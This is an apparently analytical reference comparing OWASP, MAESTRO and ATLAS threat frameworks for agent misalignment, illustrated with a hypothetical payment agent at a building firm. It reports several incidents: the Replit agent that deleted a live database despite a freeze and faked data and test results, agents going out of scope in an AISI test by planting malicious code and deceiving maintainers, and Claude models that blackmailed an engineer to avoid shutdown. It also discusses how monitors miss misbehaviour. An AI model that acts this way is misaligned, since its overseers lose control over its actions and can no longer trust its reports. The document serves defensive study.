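OWASP covers at least 11 of the 19 items in identity and provenance, which contradicts the stronger claim in the study's summary that no framework covers a majority of any category. This minimum follows from OWASP's average score of 2.16 in that category. If a share *f* of the items score at least 2, and so count as covered, the average can be no higher than 1 + 2*f*, which requires all of those items to score 3. An average of 2.16 therefore means *f* is at least 0.58, or 11 of the 19 items.

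### Who scored, and what the inventory contains

The study doesn't name the people who scored the frameworks or report whether two of them would have agreed. Agreement matters because so many results depend on the middle score. Scorers could disagree, for example, about whether general advice on human approval indirectly covers an item about tired reviewers or is too vague to count. If a stricter scorer had lowered a quarter of OWASP's 98 middle scores to 1, its coverage would have fallen from 65.3% to about 53%, roughly the same as ATLAS.

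The choice of inventory matters at least as much. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) made a similar count for threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. OWASP's guidance covered 17% of those threats, and none of the 11 defences covered more than 34%. The two studies used different lists, so their results don't contradict each other. A company that sees only one of the percentages could easily mistake it for a general measure of quality.

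None of Crew Scaler's nine categories is about misalignment, and its method explains why. The prompts told the AI model to "reason adversarially" about each component, so it mostly proposed attacks. The threats also had to be specific to systems of several agents, which excludes misbehavior by a single agent such as the building firm's payment agent. One entry begins with attackers who manipulate cost figures, although the behavior it describes sounds like gaming a metric. Agents that share a bonus for efficiency send their expensive work through another agent so that their own costs look low.

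The study mentions misaligned goals and reward hacking in its account of how threats to agents have developed, but neither is a scoring category. A framework could therefore score highly without addressing agents that pursue the wrong objective, so OWASP's 65.3% is not evidence about its coverage of misalignment. Better scores on non-determinism wouldn't show that a framework covers misalignment either, since the payment agent might pursue its target the same way every time.

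### What OWASP's multi-agent guide lacked

In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt proposed 17 additional classes of threat for OWASP's multi-agent guide, drawing on research into how groups of agents fail. They judged that the guide covered seven of these partly and the other ten not at all. By this reference's count, 14 of the 17 need no attacker, compared with about six of the 50 threats in MAESTRO's original layers.

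| Proposed class | Coverage in OWASP's guide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metric overfitting | None | Agents add certain keywords to their output to pass an automatic check |
| Emergent covert coordination | None | Agents learn to coordinate without their monitors noticing |
| Goal drift in delegated chains | Partial | One agent changes the plan, and the next completes a task that nobody asked for |
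| Emergent collusion | Partial | A checking agent accepts everything so that the group's success rate stays high |
| Trust misuse between legitimate agents | Partial | An agent overstates its success so that the checking agent won't undo its work |
| Emergent insider threats | Partial | Agents attack a checking agent because their objectives conflict with its task |

Goal drift here resembles the game of telephone, in which a message changes as each player passes it on. Such drift is usually an error. The other five classes in the table describe misalignment or something close to it.

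The misreporting agent is the most relevant to the building firm. Suppose the firm adds a second agent to check payments before they leave the bank. The payment agent falsely tells the checking agent that the timber merchant has confirmed the old account, and the checking agent approves the payment. Both agents are genuine and neither has been compromised. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt point out that OWASP covers deception by compromised agents and impostors, but not by an agent in its proper role that is protecting its own results.

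They are right about OWASP's entry on rogue agents in multi-agent systems. But OWASP's threat table now defines T7 to include deceptive behaviour with no malicious input, so T7 would cover the false confirmation. The gap is therefore narrower than their table suggests, though a team that read only the multi-agent entries would still miss this kind of failure.

Their proposals rest on judgement and short hypothetical scenarios. They describe the approach as anticipatory, meaning that it considers what is possible and not only what people have observed. This is a reasonable way to find gaps in a list of threats, but it doesn't show how often the missing threats occur.

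### Why a full crosswalk does not prove coverage

A crosswalk between two frameworks looks like an easier way to check coverage. If every row is filled in, a company might conclude that the second framework covers everything in the first.

Matching a category in one framework to a category in another doesn't show that the second category covers the first. People usually match two categories when at least some events fit both, but the second covers the first only if every event that fits the first also fits the second.

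For example, someone could reasonably match OWASP's ASI10, Rogue Agents, to MAESTRO's Agent Goal Manipulation, since an agent that an attacker has turned against its owner fits both. But the payment agent that secretly renewed its own subscription fits only ASI10, because MAESTRO's entry requires an attacker. The row would be filled, but nothing in MAESTRO's layers would prompt the firm to look for the hidden payment.

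Matches are even less reliable when chained. MAESTRO's Agent Goal Manipulation also overlaps with prompt injection in ATLAS. A company that followed the matches from ASI10 through MAESTRO to ATLAS would therefore end at prompt injection, which has no connection with the hidden payment, even though each step was sensible.

A crosswalk also compares frameworks only with each other. One that matched OWASP's agent lists, MAESTRO and ATLAS would have no row for gaming a metric, so it would not show that all three lack it. Its compilers could add to each row an event that fits both categories and an event that fits only one, which would make the crosswalk more informative but would soon require them to look at real incidents.

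The labels in the tables that follow are this reference's own classifications, except where a table credits a framework's publisher.

### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent writes, tests and publishes programs that people describe in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, built a prototype with it in a few hours and then began blogging about the service on 12 July 2025. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of a report by The Register, gives a day-by-day account of what happened next.

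On 18 July, Lemkin complained that the Replit agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test (a small automatic check that part of a program works). Lemkin then discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, despite Lemkin's order to freeze all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

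When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorisation, panicked when its queries returned nothing, and broken an instruction to wait for human approval. It also said that rolling back to an earlier state was impossible, but on 19 July Lemkin found that the rollback worked. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that includes database changes.

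Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company introduced automatic separation of development and live databases, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. On 20 July, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. Lemkin also said that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, and that he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to do this.

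Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts, and later summaries have altered them. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. It also says the agent made up data to hide the deletion, but in The Register's account, the agent was using fake data to hide bugs, and Lemkin complained about it before he reported the deletion.

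The order of events affects the diagnosis, because an agent that invents data to make broken software appear to work is gaming its task, while one that does so to hide a deletion is concealing what it did. Researchers who use only the summary would record the concealment and miss the gaming.

| Framework | Label | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | ASI10 Rogue Agents (OWASP's own label) | The agent broke its instructions, and nobody attacked it | Whether its false reports were deception or error |
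| MAESTRO | Layer 4, Deployment and Infrastructure | An agent used for development could reach the live database | The agent ignored the freeze and misreported its work |
| ATLAS | No exact match; Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation is closest | How the agent destroyed the data | There was no adversary |

Careful analysts could still disagree about which OWASP label fits. One might choose ASI10 and treat the case as misalignment, because the agent repeatedly ignored clear instructions and gave false reports. Another might choose ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, because the agent may have lost track of the instruction and used a tool it should never have had. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and Lemkin concluded that Replit had no way to enforce one.

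The false claim about the rollback doesn't settle the argument. Lemkin thought the agent had either made it up or not known about the recovery options, and the second would be an ordinary error. The agent's remark about panicking is also weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without an accurate record of why it acted. The fake reports and the false account of the unit test are stronger evidence for the first analyst's view, because they made unfinished work look successful. Most summaries of the incident leave them out or misplace them.

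Help Net Security reports a third view from OWASP, which emphasises that an attacker could use prompt injection to exploit the same permissions that were behind this unprovoked failure. This overlap gives companies good reason to fix the permissions without waiting for the analysts to agree, but it doesn't explain why the agent misreported its work.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

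In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six. News outlets described them in different terms. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) used the language of OWASP's ASI10. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) emphasized models that hid mistakes and broke rules. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) used the broadest term. A researcher who searched news archives for "misalignment" might find only one of these articles.

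In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

In the best-known case, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed public and restricted files linked to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026). The company said the agent had seen aggregate data and file names but no patient records.

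The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He said that "at this stage" nobody was believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The agent may also have compromised three other government systems, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

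| Framework | Label | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse, or ASI10 if the agent went beyond its task | The agent used access that it should not have had | What the agent was trying to achieve |
| MAESTRO | Layer 7, Agent Ecosystem, with Privilege Escalation across layers | An agent can gain unauthorised access without an attacker | The months that passed before Australia knew |
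| ATLAS | Exploit Public-Facing Application, if the agent used a flaw in the portal | What the portal's defenders could look for | The intruder may have had no hostile aim |

An analyst in the Australian government and an analyst at OpenAI could label the incident differently and both be right. The government did not run the agent, so its analyst would see an outsider opening restricted files, which is a breach of confidentiality even if the files contained no personal information. The ATLAS technique fits that view well, and OWASP's older list for web applications might too. OWASP's agent list is of little use for a portal that contains no agent.

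OpenAI's analyst has to explain why the agent went there. The list of files it opened isn't enough, because the portal's logs could look the same in three different cases. If the agent's task was to collect health statistics, it might have recognised that some files were off limits and opened them to finish the job, which would be misalignment. It might have made an honest mistake if the portal provided restricted files without warning. Or somebody might have told it to test the security of government websites, in which case that person would be mainly at fault.

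The case also shows a weakness in the rule used by *The Agent Incident Registry*, which applies ASI10 to harmful behaviour outside an agent's authorised scope. OpenAI had no right to authorise access to Australia's restricted files, so an analyst needs to record whose authorisation counts. Otherwise, an agent that broke into the portal on its owner's instructions would count as acting within its scope.

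### Agents outside the scope of a British test

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models as agents in simulated computer networks, where each had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, and then reviewed all 122 runs.

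The reviewers counted 19 actions by agents against real people and organisations on the internet, across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, deceive the people overseeing the project and disguise its own activity. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

Another agent left instructions for other AI systems to follow. Some later agents found and used accounts an earlier agent had left behind, so runs meant to be separate affected one another.

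AISI's figures show how unevenly the behaviour was distributed.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the scope | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the models suggests the test's design doesn't fully explain the behavior. But nine of 43 runs is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity that later agents built on.

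AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* reports that these agents had not broken out of their test environment, unlike the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face.

| Framework | Label | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agents exceeded the test's scope, and no attacker directed them | Nobody had told the agents exactly where the scope ended |
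| MAESTRO | Layers 1, 4 and 5 | A model that kept looking for a way through, open internet access and monitoring that was not built to watch the tests | Layer 1 has no entry for what the model did |
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, for the instructions left for other AI systems | What the owners of those systems would need to detect | The "adversary" was a test agent whose operator did not want the attack |

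There is a good case for calling this misalignment, because the agents used means the institute had not intended, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs the task was misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the scope. But AISI says agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

A second analyst could classify the incident as a mistake in the test's design. The institute had asked the agents to solve a hacking challenge and given them an open internet connection. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the technical report lists five possible contributing factors, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. An agent that believed the open-source project was part of the simulation might have been trying to follow its instructions.

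Huang drew the same distinction when labelling OpenAI's models "misaligned" and Anthropic's "mistaken". AISI is not certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. Under Huang's scheme, the case could therefore get either label, and the label might differ between runs.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want. The term applies regardless of what the agent believed. It describes the AISI case well and would also suit the gym booking, but it would group an agent that knowingly attacked a stranger with one that thought the stranger was fictional. AISI can partly fix the mistaken belief by writing clearer instructions, while a knowing attack would be a problem for Anthropic.

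AISI plans to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. Until somebody establishes what the agents understood in each run, the cause belongs under "undetermined", as it does for the June deposits. OWASP's list, MAESTRO and ATLAS have no such label, so an analyst using them would have to add it.

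## Whether defences against attackers also contain misaligned agents

The lack of a misalignment category would matter less if the controls a company installs against attackers also contained an agent that caused harm without being attacked. OWASP makes a case of this kind in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. With older software, one team could handle harmful behaviour that no attacker had caused, and another could handle attacks. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* (2026), OWASP argues that this division fails once an agent can change code and access live data, because an overly broad permission is then both a safety flaw and a security gap. Its example is the Replit agent that deleted a live database. No attacker was involved, but one could have exploited the same permissions through prompt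 injection. Help Net Security concludes that containing the two problems is "the same job".

The argument has three steps:

1. Attackers and misaligned agents do their damage through the same permissions.
2. Limiting those permissions therefore limits both kinds of damage.
3. So one set of controls serves for both.

OWASP uses the argument mainly to recommend that companies plan governance, monitoring and incident response for both problems together. A security team could easily go further and assume that a good defence against a list of attacks also deals with misalignment.

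### Whether both kinds of damage use the same permissions

Defences against attackers mostly contain misaligned agents too, because an agent can move money, delete records or send email only with the tools and access rights it has, wherever its objective came from. According to *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained* (McClellan, 2026), the PocketOS agent had write access to the live database, and nobody had to confirm its actions. McClellan describes the task as legitimate but says the agent completed it in the wrong environment and on the wrong data. The founder complained that the agent had no permission, but forbidding an action doesn't remove the access that makes it possible. An attacker who took over the agent would have had the same access.

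Harm that an agent does with words is an exception. In *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, the software developer Velida describes Biotrackr, a personal health assistant whose 12 tools can only read data. It could still underestimate the user's calorie intake every day, and Velida warns that such answers might look plausible for weeks. The Replit agent also needed no special permission to claim falsely that nobody could restore the database.

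### Least privilege and least agency

Least privilege is the long-established rule that a person or program should have only the access its job requires. OWASP's Top 10 for agents adds "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Auth0, which sells login software, says least agency differs from least privilege because it also concerns how freely an agent can use its access without checking with a person.

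At the building firm, least privilege would remove the payment agent's access to the archive of old accounts, which it doesn't need to pay current suppliers. Least agency would let it keep its access to the bank but make it ask before paying an account for the first time.

The table applies four controls to the five ways in which the firm's $48,000 could have gone astray.

| Control | Injected invoice | Ambiguous instruction | Gamed metric | Concealed objective | Backdoor |
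|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that strips hidden text from invoices | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Payment software that accepts only accounts a clerk has verified | Stops it | No effect, because the van company is a real supplier | Stops it | No effect, because the firm already pays the software company | Stops it |
| A phone call to the supplier before any large payment | Probably stops it | Probably stops it | Probably stops it | Probably stops it | Probably stops it |
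| A daily limit on payments | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss |

Only the filter depends on an attacker having put something in the invoice. The other three would be worth having even if the firm never found out why a payment went wrong, which supports OWASP's argument.

A spending limit may still protect the firm less well against one cause than another, because the most the firm can lose is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. With a daily limit of $10,000, the firm could lose up to $30,000 in three days and $300,000 in thirty. A supplier who hasn't been paid will soon complain, but a payment that the agent has mislabelled, and that leaves no supplier short, may go unnoticed until somebody audits the accounts.

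Software also has to enforce approval, because a model can lose or ignore an instruction to ask for it. AHEAD, a technology consultancy, describes an agent that deleted about 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting. The agent's context window (the text a model can take into account at once) filled up during the job, and the software dropped the instruction when it condensed the earlier text. This was an error, not misalignment, but a written instruction would do no better against a model inclined to ignore it. An email program that deletes nothing until the user clicks a button works in both cases.

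OWASP recommends such controls for highly autonomous agents. Cyber Security News lists "deterministic enforcement hooks", which are ordinary code that applies a fixed rule whatever the model outputs. It also lists kill switches and circuit breakers, which cut an agent off when it exceeds some limit.

None of this helps much when an agent causes harm while doing its assigned job. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* warns that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would probably not approve. Snyk's *Rogue agents* adds that each of a rogue agent's actions can look reasonable, so rules that check one action at a time may miss a harmful pattern. Suppose the payment agent raises its count of closed bills by paying the easy ones first and putting off any with untidy paperwork. Every payment is correct and within the limits, but some small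 suppliers wait months for their money. The firm can't solve this by removing a permission, because the agent is only doing what the firm permitted.

### Defences designed around an attacker

The last step of the argument, that the same controls work against both attackers and misaligned agents, is the weakest. An input filter does nothing when an agent misbehaves without hostile input. Some agent design rules have the same limitation, though less obviously.

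Help Net Security describes a defence from Meta called the "Agents Rule of Two", which builds on Willison's lethal trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent may have any two of these properties without human approval, but if it has all three, a person must approve its actions.

The building firm's agent has all three properties, so the rule would require approval. The firm could instead have a clerk type in the details of each invoice, so that the agent no longer reads anything from outside. The agent would then have only two of the properties and could pay bills without approval. That would be a reasonable defence against the injected invoice, but the agent would be as likely as before to pay an old account to improve its figures, and nobody would check the payment.

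Monitoring can also depend on an attacker changing the agent's behaviour. LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, recommends recording how an agent normally behaves and raising an alert when it departs from that baseline. This suits goal hijacking, where an agent behaves normally until an attacker redirects it. If the payment agent has searched the archive for usable accounts since its first day, those searches are part of the baseline and would not raise an alert.

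LatticeFlow AI's baseline also includes invariant properties, which are conditions that should always hold. These are more useful against misalignment because they don't depend on the agent's past behaviour. If the firm's rule is that no payment may follow a failed account check, the monitor will flag the first payment that breaks it.

Velida's suggestions for Biotrackr differ in the same way. One is an alert whenever the agent uses more than five tools to answer a question, since one to three is normal. That would catch a sudden change in behaviour after a model update, but not an agent that picks the right tool and misreports the result. Another is to compare the agent's answers with what its tools returned, which could catch the misreporting even if the agent had always done it. Velida also keeps the agent on a fixed version of the model so that the provider can't change it unnoticed.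 This prevents updates from introducing new problems, but doesn't remove any that the chosen version already has.

Cisco says that an agent that drifted "on its own" needs different controls from one that was pushed. But most of the controls it suggests for its new category are also common defences against attackers: least privilege, approval for consequential actions, restricted network access and complete audit trails. The more distinctive ones are task definitions and stop conditions that the agent can't change, and independent checks on the outcome.

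An independent check would make the metric much harder to game. If the firm counted a bill as closed only when the timber merchant confirmed receipt, the agent would gain nothing by paying the wrong account. A team that thought only about attackers would have little reason to look at how the firm measures its agent.

Cisco and OWASP therefore disagree less than they seem to. Largely the same controls limit the damage whether an attacker or misalignment causes it, which is enough to support OWASP's argument, but the controls that make damage less likely are often different.

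### Who can carry out OWASP's mitigations

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups defences for agents by the part of the system they protect: the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness (its word for scaffolding) and the tools. A company that rents a model can usually control much of the other three parts but can't retrain the model.

OWASP does not sort its mitigations by who can use them. The table sorts the mitigations for T7 (Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors) and ASI10 (Rogue Agents) this way. Velida quotes the seven ASI10 mitigations in full. The last two columns are judgements that OWASP did not make.

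| Mitigation | Entry | Who could carry it out | Effect on a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse harmful tasks | T7 | The developer | Makes misbehaviour less likely |
| Enforce policy restrictions | T7 | The deploying company | Limits damage if software enforces them |
| Require human confirmation for high-risk actions | T7 | The deploying company | Limits damage |
| Keep logs and monitor them | T7 | The deploying company | Helps to find the cause afterwards |
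| Test for inconsistent behaviour and attack the system to find faults | T7 | Both | Finds some problems |
| Use models that verify truthfulness | T7 | Nobody yet, except for claims that somebody can check against records | Could expose deception |
| Keep signed, unalterable logs | ASI10 | The deploying company | Preserves the evidence |
| Separate systems into trust zones, with sandboxes and least privilege | ASI10 | The deploying company | Limits damage |
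| Watch for abnormal behaviour, including with watchdog agents | ASI10 | The deploying company, in part | Catches changes and broken rules |
| Provide kill switches, credential revocation and quarantine | ASI10 | The deploying company | Stops the agent once somebody notices |
| Verify identity and enforce a signed list of the agent's tools and goals | ASI10 | The deploying company for identity and tools; nobody yet for goals | Blocks tools that are not on the list |
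| Repeat behavioural checks with challenge tasks | ASI10 | The deploying company can set the tasks; nobody can yet certify a model from them | Finds problems that the tasks happen to trigger |
| Require new checks and human approval before an agent returns to work | ASI10 | The deploying company | Delays a repeat |

The deploying company can implement most of these measures itself, which is the strongest practical point in OWASP's favour. But they mostly limit damage or help with the investigation. Only the first is meant to change what the model is inclined to do, and the companies that read the list generally can't implement it.

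OWASP's threat table helps explain the entries marked "nobody yet". In the row about rogue agents in multi-agent systems, OWASP acknowledges that "cryptographic attestation mechanisms for LLMs do not yet exist". A company can use cryptography to prove that a message came from a particular agent, as Velida does for Biotrackr's access to its database. But it can't prove in the same way that the model behind the agent is pursuing the right objective, because signing a list of goals proves only who wrote the list.

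Truthfulness is hard to verify for a similar reason. The firm can check a payment's label against the name on the receiving account, but it has no similar record for checking the agent's explanation of why it made the payment. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models often left their cheating out of their written reasoning.

Velida's application, Biotrackr, had part of each of the seven ASI10 mitigations but none in full. Disabling the agent's identity would cut off its access within seconds and leave the rest of the application running, but a person first had to notice the problem and run the command. The logs were detailed, but an administrator could have altered them. Velida considered this a reasonable baseline for a side project with a single agent. A company that lets an agent make payments would need to go further, particularly with automatic alerts.

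OWASP also makes its most useful advice harder to find. Its threat list has six playbooks of detailed mitigations, and it assigns T7 only to the first, whose stated goal begins with preventing attackers from manipulating an agent's intent. One step in that playbook is to count how often an agent tries to change its goals. For the payment agent, the count would have stayed at zero, because closing bills was its goal from the start. Another step, flagging high-risk actions that the system first refused and later approved, fits this case much better.

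The third playbook contains the controls that would have helped the building firm most, including explicit approval for any tool that handles money, access that expires after each use, and sandboxes that reset after each tool runs. OWASP assigns that playbook to tool misuse, privilege compromise and several other threats, but not to misalignment (T7). A team that looked up misalignment would find human confirmation in one line of the threat table and could miss the playbook's more detailed controls.

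OWASP does fairly well on the fourth coverage question. Its defences would limit much of the damage from a misaligned agent, and a company deploying the agent can implement most of them. They are much less useful for discovering that an agent has a bad objective, and almost useless for correcting it.

### The same question for MAESTRO and ATLAS

MAESTRO leaves more to the team, which plans its own mitigations after finding the threats. A team that has not considered that an agent might game a metric is unlikely to plan for it. The first version suggests formal verification, which most companies could not carry out. The Trust Control Plane in version 2 is more promising, because its limits would apply whatever an agent's reasons for acting, and the company could run it without the developer's help. The team would still have to set the limits.

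ATLAS does better on this question than on the other three. Two of its mitigations, human approval for consequential actions and limits on retries and spending, apply even when there is no attacker, and the building firm could use both. A limit on retries might have stopped the agent from looking for another account after the first one failed its check. ATLAS also recommends alignment training, but that is the developer's responsibility rather than the firm's.

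The ATLAS mitigation that restricts an agent's tools after it reads untrusted data would help in some cases by luck. The agent that paid the old account had just read an invoice from outside the firm, so the restriction would have applied. The agent that renewed its own subscription was reacting to news in the firm's mailbox, and the restriction would not have applied if that news came from a colleague and the firm treated internal email as trusted.

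### What developers can do through training

Companies that deploy a model can do little about its objectives, so much depends on how well its developers can shape them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In earlier tests that used fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes pursued a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

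The researchers think the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When it acted as an agent, it relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

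They then compared several kinds of extra training, using the average result on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (millions of tokens) | Misaligned behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | About 30 | 15 |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 | About 3 |
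| A larger set of those examples | About 85 | About 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 | About the same as the larger set |

The result for advice is the most encouraging. In that training the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the model had to apply what it learned to a different situation. The result depended heavily on the quality of the examples. In one step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

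In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That is a large improvement, but the remaining rate is still too high to trust the model with sensitive work such as managing accounts.

Training directly on cases like those in the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

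The same problem affects the challenge tasks that OWASP recommends for rogue agents. Passing shows only that an agent behaves well on those tasks, so a company that sets the same few every week may learn less than it expects.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model is old and the effect may have since disappeared, but the finding suggests that a company that gives its agent a different name and different instructions shouldn't assume the developer's test results apply unchanged.

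Anthropic credits these methods and other changes for better alignment since Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude Opus 5.5 still cheated in some of the tests by Phan and colleagues.

### Developers' risk reports and outside review

Developers also publish their own estimates of how much risk remains. In August 2026, Anthropic released a report covering February to July. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

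Outside reviewers sometimes see more than customers can. METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In October it published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. Its main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, rather than that the safeguards or alignment training were good enough.

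Outside reviewers sometimes see more than customers do. METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It also promised to publish an updated review if the public version changed in ways that materially affected its opinions. Customers can't check the redacted passages, but they can read the opinion of a reviewer who has seen them.

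Anthropic's August report covers catastrophic risks and includes little about supplier payments. A model could correctly be rated "low" for those risks and still send $48,000 to an old account.

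## How security teams use the frameworks

In published accounts, security teams use OWASP's lists, MAESTRO and ATLAS to model threats to a system before launch, plan red-team tests, write detection rules, choose or sell products, and show auditors that they considered the risks. Some of these accounts describe a change to a working system, but others only match a design to a framework's categories, which doesn't by itself make the system safer.

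### Modelling a system before launch

Bishop Fox compares MAESTRO with STRIDE using an invented agent that books business flights. In the simplest version, the agent only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles in an internal database. STRIDE is enough for this version because an ordinary program doing the same job would face much the same threats.

When the agent then gains access to airlines' booking systems and the company's approval process, Bishop Fox switches to MAESTRO and describes a threat for each layer. In Layer 2, for example, an attacker plants text in a vendor's document so that the agent remembers the wrong vendor as the approved one.

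The last version combines the two frameworks and adds the people and outside systems that interact with the agent, such as an employee who mixes up the day and month, or an airline that moves costs from the ticket price into fees to make its flight look cheapest. Some flaws appear in both frameworks. For example, an agent that can edit the approvals database has excessive permissions under Layer 4 of MAESTRO and poses a tampering threat under STRIDE. A team using either framework would remove the agent's write access.

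Bishop Fox's agent was hypothetical, but Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built the one they describe in *Securing Agentic AI*. It watches a network for attacks and reports them on a dashboard. It also keeps a history of past attacks to help decide how long to record traffic when something looks wrong.

The researchers listed ten threats and assigned them to MAESTRO's layers. They rated each threat from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability, meaning how easily an adversary could carry it out, and multiplied the three ratings. These are five of the ten:

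| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | Yes |
| Planning and reasoning exploitation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | No |
| Memory and context manipulation | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | No |
| Goal manipulation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | No |
| Knowledge base poisoning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | Yes |

To test resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second. The time between dashboard updates rose from the normal seven or eight seconds to more than 13. To test poisoning, they edited the agent's history file by hand to add 20 fake records of severe attacks. The agent then recorded traffic for much longer than its usual 34 seconds or so, which produced a huge file and slowed detection. Bad data in Layer 2 thus overloaded the system in Layer 4, which is the kind of chain that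 teams using MAESTRO are supposed to look for.

The poisoning test also casts doubt on the scores. The researchers had rated this threat as hard to exploit, but after the test they called it a "low-effort, high-impact attack". The top rating for exploitability would have raised its score from 9 to 27, the same score as resource exhaustion.

The formula is a poor fit for misalignment. If a failure involves no attacker, an analyst would naturally give it the lowest rating for exploitability, which would cap its score at 9 out of 27. Goal manipulation got that score. The researchers' example was an agent that drifts into favouring performance over security, and they did not test it.

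Zambare and colleagues conclude that their results confirm MAESTRO's value for finding threats. The tests show that both attacks work on this agent, but an engineer without MAESTRO would probably have thought of flooding a network monitor with traffic. The researchers did not compare MAESTRO with another method or test the defences they proposed. Their tables also disagree about which layer some threats belong to. Supply chain compromise, for instance, is in Layer 6 in one table and Layer 2 in another, which in a large company could change which team has to deal with it.

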